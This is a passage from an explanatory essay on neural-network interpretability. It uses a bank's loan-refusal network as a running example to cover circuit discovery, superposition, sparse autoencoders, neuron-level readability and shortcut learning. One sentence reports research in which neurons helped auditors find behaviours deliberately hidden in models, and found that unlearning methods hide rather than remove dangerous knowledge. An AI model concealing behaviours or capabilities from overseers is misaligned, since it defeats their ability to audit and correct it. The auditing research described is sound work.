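Training also doesn't mark which numbers belong together. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. The first step is already difficult because the obvious parts, neurons and layers, often don't correspond to separate jobs. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The right label for a part may also be one that nobody has thought of.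 Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add 9 and 5 and subtract 12, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

### Complete access to a microprocessor

Engineers understand microprocessors at every level, so a microprocessor can be used to test methods of analysis. A method that works should produce the explanation engineers already have. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods this way.

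Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, were connected. A simulation built from this wiring diagram could run the original games and show the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran the opening seconds of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, treating each game as a different animal behaviour.

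Electrical engineering students learn to understand such a chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and an arithmetic unit operates on numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would reveal anything like this hierarchy.

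One of Jonas and Kording's methods was to damage the chip, much as brain researchers learn from injuries. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. All three games failed for 1,560 of the transistors, two failed for 200, and only one failed for 186. The rest made no difference. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that the transistors that stopped only *Donkey Kong* are *Donkey Kong* transistors. They carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need during its first moments and the others did not. An investigator who disabled the neurons of the bank's network one by one could make the same mistake. She might find one whose removal reverses the refusal and call it the refusal neuron, when it does a small job that many other decisions also depend on.

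Jonas and Kording also compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the point most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors showed a strong relationship, much like brain cells that respond to particular sights. But they knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they showed as examples had no direct role in setting the brightness. The relationship probably came from differences between stages of the game.

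Some of the other methods found real features of the chip, but their findings did not amount to the textbook explanation of how it works. A program that reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

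This is strong evidence that complete data do not produce understanding by themselves, but weaker evidence about what better methods could achieve. The experiments covered only the start of three games, and Jonas and Kording say they were checking a naive use of the methods. They expect clearer results from experiments that isolate one computation, for instance by controlling which instructions the chip runs, and from researchers who already know to look for an adder. They don't dismiss the wiring diagram either, since the simulation depended on it.

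Someone investigating a neural network can control her experiments more tightly than they did. She can run two applications through it that differ in one fact and compare every activation. But she has no textbook to check her conclusions against, because nobody planned the parts of the bank's network the way the chip's designers planned its adders.

### How hard it is to find a short explanation

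Since no person can read all of a network's weights, a program might search them for an explanation short enough to read. Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied how much computation such searches need when a model's inputs are all yes-or-no facts (*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, 2020).

Suppose a linear score gives 5 points for unpaid debts, 2 for a recent move, 2 for having no savings and 1 for a short bank history, and the bank refuses anyone with 6 points or more. An applicant with all four has 10 points. The smallest change that would reverse the refusal is to clear the debts, which leaves 5 points. The smallest sufficient reason, meaning the fewest facts that guarantee a refusal whatever the others are, is the debts and the move, which total 7. A program can find both by starting with the largest numbers and working down.

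In a network, how much one fact matters depends on the other facts, so this shortcut fails and the program may have to try combinations one by one. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose which 20 of 100 facts to change. Trying them all would take about 17 million years at a million runs of the network per second.

Cleverer methods exist, but Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change for a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a program can quickly check a proposed answer, but a method that always found answers quickly would also solve many other hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. In the following table, "easy" means that the computing time grows at a manageable rate as the model gets bigger.

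| Question about one decision | Linear score | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| If only some facts are known, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

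The results broadly support the common belief that networks are harder to explain than simpler models, but the ranking depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, which have a reputation for being easy to read. The last question is hard to answer exactly for linear scores, although a program can efficiently approximate the number for a linear score and probably can't for a network.

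Those questions are about the facts in the application, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar ones about the neurons inside a network. They call a set of connected neurons a sufficient circuit if it reproduces the network's output by itself. They prove that finding one below a given size is NP-complete even for a single input, and that the problem remains hard in shallow networks. Under the usual assumptions, no efficient method can always find a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

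Finding a small circuit that works for every input is even harder. In the income-gap network, *h*₁ alone is enough for the applicant with (5, 3), but covering all applicants takes both neurons. If an investigator tested *h*₁ only on people who had overstated their income, it would pass every time. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between working for some inputs and working for all of them partly explains why researchers sometimes find circuits that match a network on their test cases but fail on other inputs.

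These are worst-case results, meaning that no efficient method works for every possible network. The proofs rely on networks that encode puzzles known to be hard, so a network trained on loan files may be much easier to search. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the general problem behind training is also intractable in theory, yet simple procedures train large networks well. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks could have a helpful structure, but read the experiments so far as evidence against it.

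If the bank's form has only 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million possible applications, and a computer could run them all through the network in about a second. It could then find the smallest change with certainty, however many weights the network has. The short form wouldn't make it easier to find a small circuit, because the time that search takes depends on the number of neurons.

A program can also look for a circuit that need not be the smallest. It can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit reproduces the decision and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change it. Adolfi and colleagues call this circuit quasi-minimal and prove that a program can find one efficiently, but it may include many unnecessary neurons. For a single input, a program can instead translate the search into a logic problem,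 which existing solvers can often solve in practice even though the search is hard in the worst case.

An answer that is easy to compute may still be hard to understand. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability, and the investigator would see even the smallest circuit as a list of unnamed neurons. One problem that Adolfi and colleagues classify as easy is finding neurons whose activation is above some threshold for every application with unpaid debts and below it for all others. The investigator could label such a neuron "debts", but she would still have to test whether the network uses it that way. Jonas and Kording found transistors that tracked the brightness of the screen without directly controlling it.

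## Finding units and circuits that mean something

A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the most famous example of a polysemantic neuron. If a neuron in the bank's network were active both for applicants with unpaid debts and for those with a new email address, the investigator could see that it was active for this applicant but wouldn't know why.

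The last layer of InceptionV1 seemed to consist almost entirely of such mixtures. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Cammarata explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that, on this view, a network that runs out of neurons stops grouping related concepts and instead combines unrelated ones, because they don't interfere with each other. The concepts that share a neuron are then nearly arbitrary, and researchers have to separate them before they can study the network. Cammarata helped produce the evidence for this view but now thinks he misread it.

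### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to record three facts about an applicant. The layer gives each fact its own pattern of activations. If we draw the three patterns as arrows on a page, they point 120 degrees apart.

| Fact | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debts | 1 | 0 |
| Recent move | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| No savings | −0.5 | −0.87 |

In this example the neurons can take negative values, and ReLU applies only when a later layer uses them. Neuron 1 changes with all three facts and neuron 2 with two of them, so neither represents a single fact.

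To read a fact back, the later layer multiplies the two activations by that fact's pattern, adds the products and applies ReLU. If unpaid debts is the only fact that applies to an applicant, the activations are 1 and 0. The sums for debts, move and savings are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so the layer recovers the fact exactly.

If the applicant has debts and has also moved recently, the two patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The sums are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which still show both facts, but at half strength. If all three facts are true, the patterns cancel out, and the applicant looks exactly like someone with no debts, no recent move and plenty of savings.

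This works better the less often the facts coincide. If each is true of 1 per cent of applicants, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 3 applications out of 10,000, compared with half of all applications if each is true of half the applicants. Superposition therefore suits concepts that are rarely active. It also works better with more neurons, because a layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions than neurons, all nearly at right angles to one another and so overlapping only a little.

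Small ReLU networks learn superposition when researchers train them on artificial data with rare concepts. Training can therefore produce superposition, but these experiments don't establish whether superposition explains the neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

### Pulling the concepts apart

If superposition is right, the investigator should look for directions instead of neurons. The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a few active features at a time. Researchers run the original network on a very large number of inputs and save the activations of one layer, a list of numbers *a* for each input. The autoencoder computes from this list how strongly each of its features is present:

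*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *a* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of weights for feature *i*, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. There are usually many more features than neurons. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original list by adding up one direction *d*ᵢ per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength:

*â* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*

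Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the following number small:

|*a* − *â*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first part penalises a bad copy, and the second penalises many features being active at once. *λ* sets the balance between them. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and gives it a label such as "unpaid debts". Researchers can test the label by strengthening or suppressing the feature and watching the output.

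This procedure does not guarantee that the features it finds are the concepts the network uses. In the example with two neurons, an applicant with debts and a recent move has the activations 0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder can rebuild these from two features at full strength, with a penalty of 2*λ*. If it adds a fourth feature, "debts and a recent move", with the direction (0.5, 0.87), the penalty is only *λ*. The penalty therefore favours the merged feature, although the layer was built to record three facts.

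The copies are also imperfect. Researchers can measure the damage by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy and running the rest of the model from there. The interpretability researcher Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that, with the best autoencoders of the time, a language model would usually predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is for a single autoencoder, and researchers have to insert several to study how features in different layers affect each other.

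Bushnaq thought that many people had missed this because papers reported the rise in error on an ordinary linear scale. A language model's error falls quickly early in training, but each later improvement takes much more computing power. A rise in error from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore undoes far more training than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the point seemed right, but that converting the rise in error into computing power is difficult because the right curve for a given model is hard to find. He guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

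Another problem is that autoencoders find features even where nothing has been learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many spots without allowing for the number that would match by chance.

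A network with random weights can serve as a control, as the salmon did. Sparse autoencoders trained on such networks also produce plausible features, and the usual summary scores often fail to show whether an autoencoder has captured anything the network learned. Some features of trained networks clearly do come from training. The others may reflect structure already in the data, which a random network can largely preserve. If the bank's data contain a cluster of students, a "student" feature might appear even in an untrained copy of the bank's network. The investigator should therefore run the same analysis on a random copy before relying on the label. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit rival hypotheses.

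John Hewitt of Columbia University doubts the more basic assumption that a direction stands for a concept. If it does, doubling the "debts" pattern should mean more debts, and adding the patterns for debts and a move should mean both. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that adding a single list of numbers to a language model's activations at four different strengths steered the model towards four different tasks. Two other lists each steered it towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the lists to have these effects, so they may be rare in a model's normal operation. He also grants that simple methods based on directions often work well. But an investigator who suppresses a "debts" direction can't assume that this removes debts and nothing else.

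### Tracing a circuit

To explain the refusal, the investigator needs to know how the features are connected, which even a perfect list of them would not show. Researchers have developed a method called circuit tracing to find these connections in language models.

They first train a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder copies a layer's activations, but a transcoder uses the layer's input to approximate its output, so its features stand in for the layer's calculation. The researchers then run the model on one text and note which features are active. They add any difference between the transcoder's output and the layer's real output as an error term, so that the results match the original model's exactly for this text.

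Next they hold some of the model's nonlinear steps fixed at the values they had for this text, including the attention pattern, which sets how much each piece of text draws on earlier pieces. With these steps fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. Suppose a language model wrote the bank's refusal, and it contains a feature for "high risk" that received an input of 2.0:

| Source | Activation | Connection | Contribution |
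|---|---|---|---|
| "Unpaid debts" feature | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "Recent move" feature | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.5 |

The researchers do this for every active feature, drop the small contributions and draw the rest as a diagram from input to output. They then suppress a feature, such as "unpaid debts", in the original model to see whether the output changes as expected from the diagram. They have used this method to trace, for example, how a language model adds two numbers.

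In this invented case, a quarter of the input to "high risk" comes from error terms that nobody can read. The connections between features can also overlap, just as concepts do, because all the features pass information through a list of numbers much shorter than the list of features. Some of the resulting links may be useless or even harmful to the model's performance, and someone reading the diagram could mistake them for part of the mechanism. The diagram also applies to only one text, because a different text would change the attention pattern and the set of active features.

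More than one circuit may pass every test. Suppose two neurons, *A* and *B*, both respond to unpaid debts, and either alone is enough to push the risk over the bank's limit. A circuit containing either neuron without the other reproduces every refusal. A program that removes unnecessary neurons one by one will keep whichever of the two it reaches last. If the investigator deletes only *A*, the refusal stands, and she might wrongly conclude that *A* has nothing to do with debts. Statisticians would call the circuit not identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits several answers equally well. Méloux and colleagues think this helps explain why findings in the field are often false or fail to carry over to new cases.

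### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026 Cammarata published the essay that rejects much of the case for superposition. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability research startup, and earlier helped develop methods for studying single neurons at OpenAI. The essay runs to 26,000 words and drew great enthusiasm online, as well as sceptical replies, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI was by then talking to Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

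Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. The original example of superposition was a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread across a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in an unusual combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it out. But no later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

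He also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but in the new version 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret, by his count. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found the same at every size. In his small networks one neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons covered specific kinds. Under superposition, neurons in the smaller networks should instead have combined more unrelated things.

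This is good evidence that faulty design, not a shortage of neurons, caused much of the confusion in InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about language models, which are far larger and have a different architecture. Cammarata's evidence about those comes from a preliminary audit of an open model, Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in such models can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 per cent have two related functions. The other 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

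Part of the difference comes from better tools and part from what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata calls this spread to related patterns recursive generalisation. Someone who had watched the neuron develop would say it has one job with offshoots, though it might seem polysemantic to someone who saw only the end result. He warns that the 90 per cent figure should be treated as tentative, because it depends on such decisions and on how many weak activations one includes.

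### What happens when the weak activations go

In a companion paper dated 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the neurons are grouped into "experts" and a router chooses a few experts for each piece of text. For each piece, the team set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that researchers interpreting the model can concentrate on the strongest activations.

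They then sorted each neuron's strong activations by the circuits it took part in, tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. Some really were polysemantic, but had few enough roles to list.

For the last test, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion pieces of text. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the activations predicted from its description, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.

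The 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. The description "debts" would distinguish a passage about unpaid credit cards from one about football, even if the neuron ignored mortgages and student loans. If a neuron rarely fires, a judge with high accuracy can still be wrong about most of the passages it picks. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 100, and a judge is right 95 per cent of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire and wrongly pick 495 others, so only about one in six of its picks would be right.

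In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but asked which prompts and documents it relied on. Interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposed testing the descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggested checking whether a reader learns more from an explanation than from the prompt alone.

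### Larger models, more neurons

All of Goodfire's results on weak activations came from one model, so another research group, inneratom-ai (2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*), ran a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The group allowed the error to rise by the same 2.9 per cent and measured the share of neurons each model had to keep for each piece of text. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it had to keep about 20 times as many. The table covers the four families of dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons for every piece of text.

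| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per piece of text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Someone with a perfect description of every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would need 33 days to read the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons behind one piece of text, at one every ten seconds without a break.

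The group also questioned the 92.2 per cent figure. Goodfire's model has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. If that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. Keeping 12 per cent would be enough if all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective mostly because the router had already sorted the text. When the group sorted the same text with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the individual piece of text.

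None of this tests whether each neuron has a single function. A model could need 286,000 neurons at a time even if every one of them had a clear description. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of the 90 per cent figure.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, also found support for readable neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they tested three standard objections to studying neurons. Most earlier descriptions of neurons were based on what makes them fire, but Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron contributes. Whenever a neuron in a language model fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.

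One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fired for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron pushed the model towards the word "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to respond to unrelated things, and an existing automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

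In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same in most of them. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Deleting one neuron at a time may therefore reveal little about how a model recalls a fact, even if every neuron involved can be interpreted.

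Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile readable neurons with superposition. She believes that typical, well-trained language models at or near full capacity compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The need for compression is much greater in the stream. For example, a model with 60 layers of 20,000 neurons has 1.2 million neurons, which might all have to communicate through a stream of 5,000 numbers. She also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Finally, she cites results from a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into working parts, which showed fewer active parts in the neuron layers than there are neurons.

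On this view, earlier researchers may have been right that language models store concepts in overlapping directions but wrong to expect the same of neurons. Reading the neurons is still not enough, because the signals between them are superposed and an investigator has to work out which neuron was responding to which.

### Describing a neuron and understanding a model

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that people can describe a neuron, that they can explain a behaviour, and that they understand a model.

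The evidence for describable neurons is fairly strong. Teams at two companies, using different methods, found that most of the neurons they examined have only a few roles. But these results mainly concern strong activations on ordinary text. Leaving out the weak activations increases error by 2.9 per cent, and by Bushnaq's reasoning the model may lose a good deal of ability as a result.

To explain a behaviour such as the refusal, the investigator would also need to know which neurons were active for this applicant, how they affected each other and how the predicted risk would have changed if one of them had been inactive. Readable neurons make this easier because she can skip the autoencoder and its copying errors. inneratom-ai credits the research lab Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful to the model's behaviour. But each circuit covers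 only one behaviour, and other circuits may fit that behaviour equally well.

Someone who understood the whole model could predict what it would do with applications unlike any it had seen. Cammarata writes that the retrained InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, but nobody has come close to understanding a leading language model that well. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Both could be right, since one can label nearly every part of a machine and still be unable to say how the parts work together. Knowing when every transistor switches in the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, for example, would not have explained how the chip ran *Donkey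 Kong*.

Other critics were less specific. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, and Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly, in *Media Monitor*'s paraphrase. Potts's description fits the essay, which Cammarata himself calls a working hypothesis, better than the November papers, which contain experiments that others can repeat. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

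### From reverse engineering to practical tests

By then, many researchers had given up on the most ambitious goal, which was to reverse engineer language models much as a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. Anthropic researchers described this hope in an influential early statement quoted by testingthewaters. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. The team now tries to directly solve specific safety problems where its skills give it an advantage, and it measures progress by experiment.

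The DeepMind team had published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, which helps to explain the change. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Potts's website, mentions similar criticisms, including that training autoencoders is more art than science and that they did worse than even simple methods on AxBench, a set of tests for detecting and steering concepts in language models. A researcher who aims at complete understanding can spend years on features that look meaningful without finding out whether they are. One who aims to detect harmful requests can test a method on new requests and learn within days whether it works and whether something simpler works better.

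*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes recent work at Anthropic that used single neurons for practical tasks, none of which required an account of the whole model. The neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did about as well as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

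Cammarata draws the opposite lesson from readable neurons, arguing that researchers can now return to studying the network itself, with AI agents running experiments on a scale no human team could manage. Agents could plausibly describe every neuron in the bank's network. The regulator's examiner only wants to know whether the network links a foreign place of birth with high risk, and she can begin to find out by changing the applications and watching the result.

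## Finding which correlations a decision rests on

Suppose the examiner changes the place of birth on a thousand applications, leaves everything else alone, and finds that a foreign place of birth raises the predicted risk. She now knows that the network responds to place of birth, but not whether place of birth is a good reason to refuse anyone. Training rewards any correlation that predicts the right answer in the training data. Some of these correlations are shortcuts, which predict the answer but are not a reason for it.

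### A true pattern that was a bad reason

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate program, which wrote out what it learned as rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

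The rule matched the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could fix that, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant patients might also receive more aggressive care, and a network could have learned from their good results that they were low-risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, a kind of linear score. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change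 it.

"Low risk because of asthma" could be a faithful explanation of a network's output, and a doctor would still be wrong to act on it. Inspecting the network would not reveal the missing fact, which is about how hospitals treat asthma patients. A bank could have the same problem. If its staff phoned every customer who had once missed a payment, and those customers then repaid better than average, a network trained on the records would learn to predict better repayment from customers who had missed one.

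Some patterns of this kind reflect the judgement of the people who collected the data. A model that Caruana and colleagues later trained on the pneumonia records predicted a lower risk for patients with no result for a certain blood test, probably because doctors rarely order the test for someone who looks healthy. The pattern would become useless if the hospital started testing everybody.

### A horse, a source tag and a Ferrari

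Researchers often call reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to read his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found something similar in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared two programs that both recognised horses well. For each program they computed heat maps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. The heat maps for a deep neural network highlighted the horse and its rider. Those for the other program, an older type of classifier that uses statistics called Fisher vectors, highlighted the lower left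 corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, and nobody had noticed that this line of text was typical of horse pictures.

The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag made the older classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its output from "car" to "horse".

The deep network's answers hardly changed without the tag, but it relied on a different shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers' software filled in the missing edges. For photographs of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they looked through the heat maps themselves, and found it only after a program had sorted the maps into groups. They then confirmed that changing the padding strongly affected the network's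 output.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal such shortcuts, because the test pictures come from the same collection and have the same tags and blue edges. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a similar problem in medicine, from a study of chest X-rays in which covering the lungs did not affect how well certain models recognised COVID-19.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that networks can also learn from patterns that, unlike a source tag, people can't see. They changed each of a set of ordinary photographs very slightly, just enough for a trained network to mistake it for a randomly chosen class, and then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels were nonsense, with unmistakable dogs labelled "ship" or "truck".

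The researchers trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for ordinary training. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger set, it scored 87.9 per cent, against 96.6 per cent for ordinary training.

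In a harsher version of the experiment, all pictures of one class got the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from visible shapes would then label real dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The network trained on these pictures still scored 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the tiny changes to the pictures must contain patterns that distinguish dogs from cats in ordinary photographs, although people don't notice them.

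These patterns help a network classify new pictures correctly, so they are not mistakes. But Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on them, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some of the tiny changes that fool a network exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, not patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for that possibility, and their experiment requires only that some of the changes exploit useful patterns in the data.

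A loan form with thirty labelled boxes can contain many fewer patterns that people can't see than a photograph with thousands of pixels. The risk of such patterns grows if the bank also gives its network several years of each customer's card payments.

### When postcode and income always agree

Suppose the bank has only ever lent in two postcodes, Hill and Dock. All its past customers in Hill earned more than £40,000 and all those in Dock earned less. Let *x*₁ be 1 for a low income and 0 otherwise, and let *x*₂ be 1 for Dock and 0 for Hill. Because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the same for every past customer, it makes no difference how a model divides its attention between them:

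risk = *c* × *x*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *x*₂

With *c* = 1 the model uses only income, and with *c* = 0 only the postcode. Every value of *c* gives the same predictions for all past customers, and so the same accuracy. Testing on customers kept out of training doesn't distinguish the models either, since those customers come from the same two groups. The models give different predictions only for people whose combination of income and postcode doesn't fit either group.

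| New applicant | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000, lives in Dock | Refuses | Refuses |
| £30,000, lives in Hill | Refuses | Approves |
| £60,000, lives in Dock | Approves | Refuses |
| £60,000, lives in Hill | Approves | Approves |

If the refused applicant earns £30,000 and has just moved to Hill, another model with an identical record would have approved her loan. The random starting weights alone may have determined which model the bank got.

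Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. Leo Breiman named it after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In Ella Scallan's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin explains that a variable can be important in one good model and unimportant in another, so one has to look at the whole set of good models to find out whether it matters in general.

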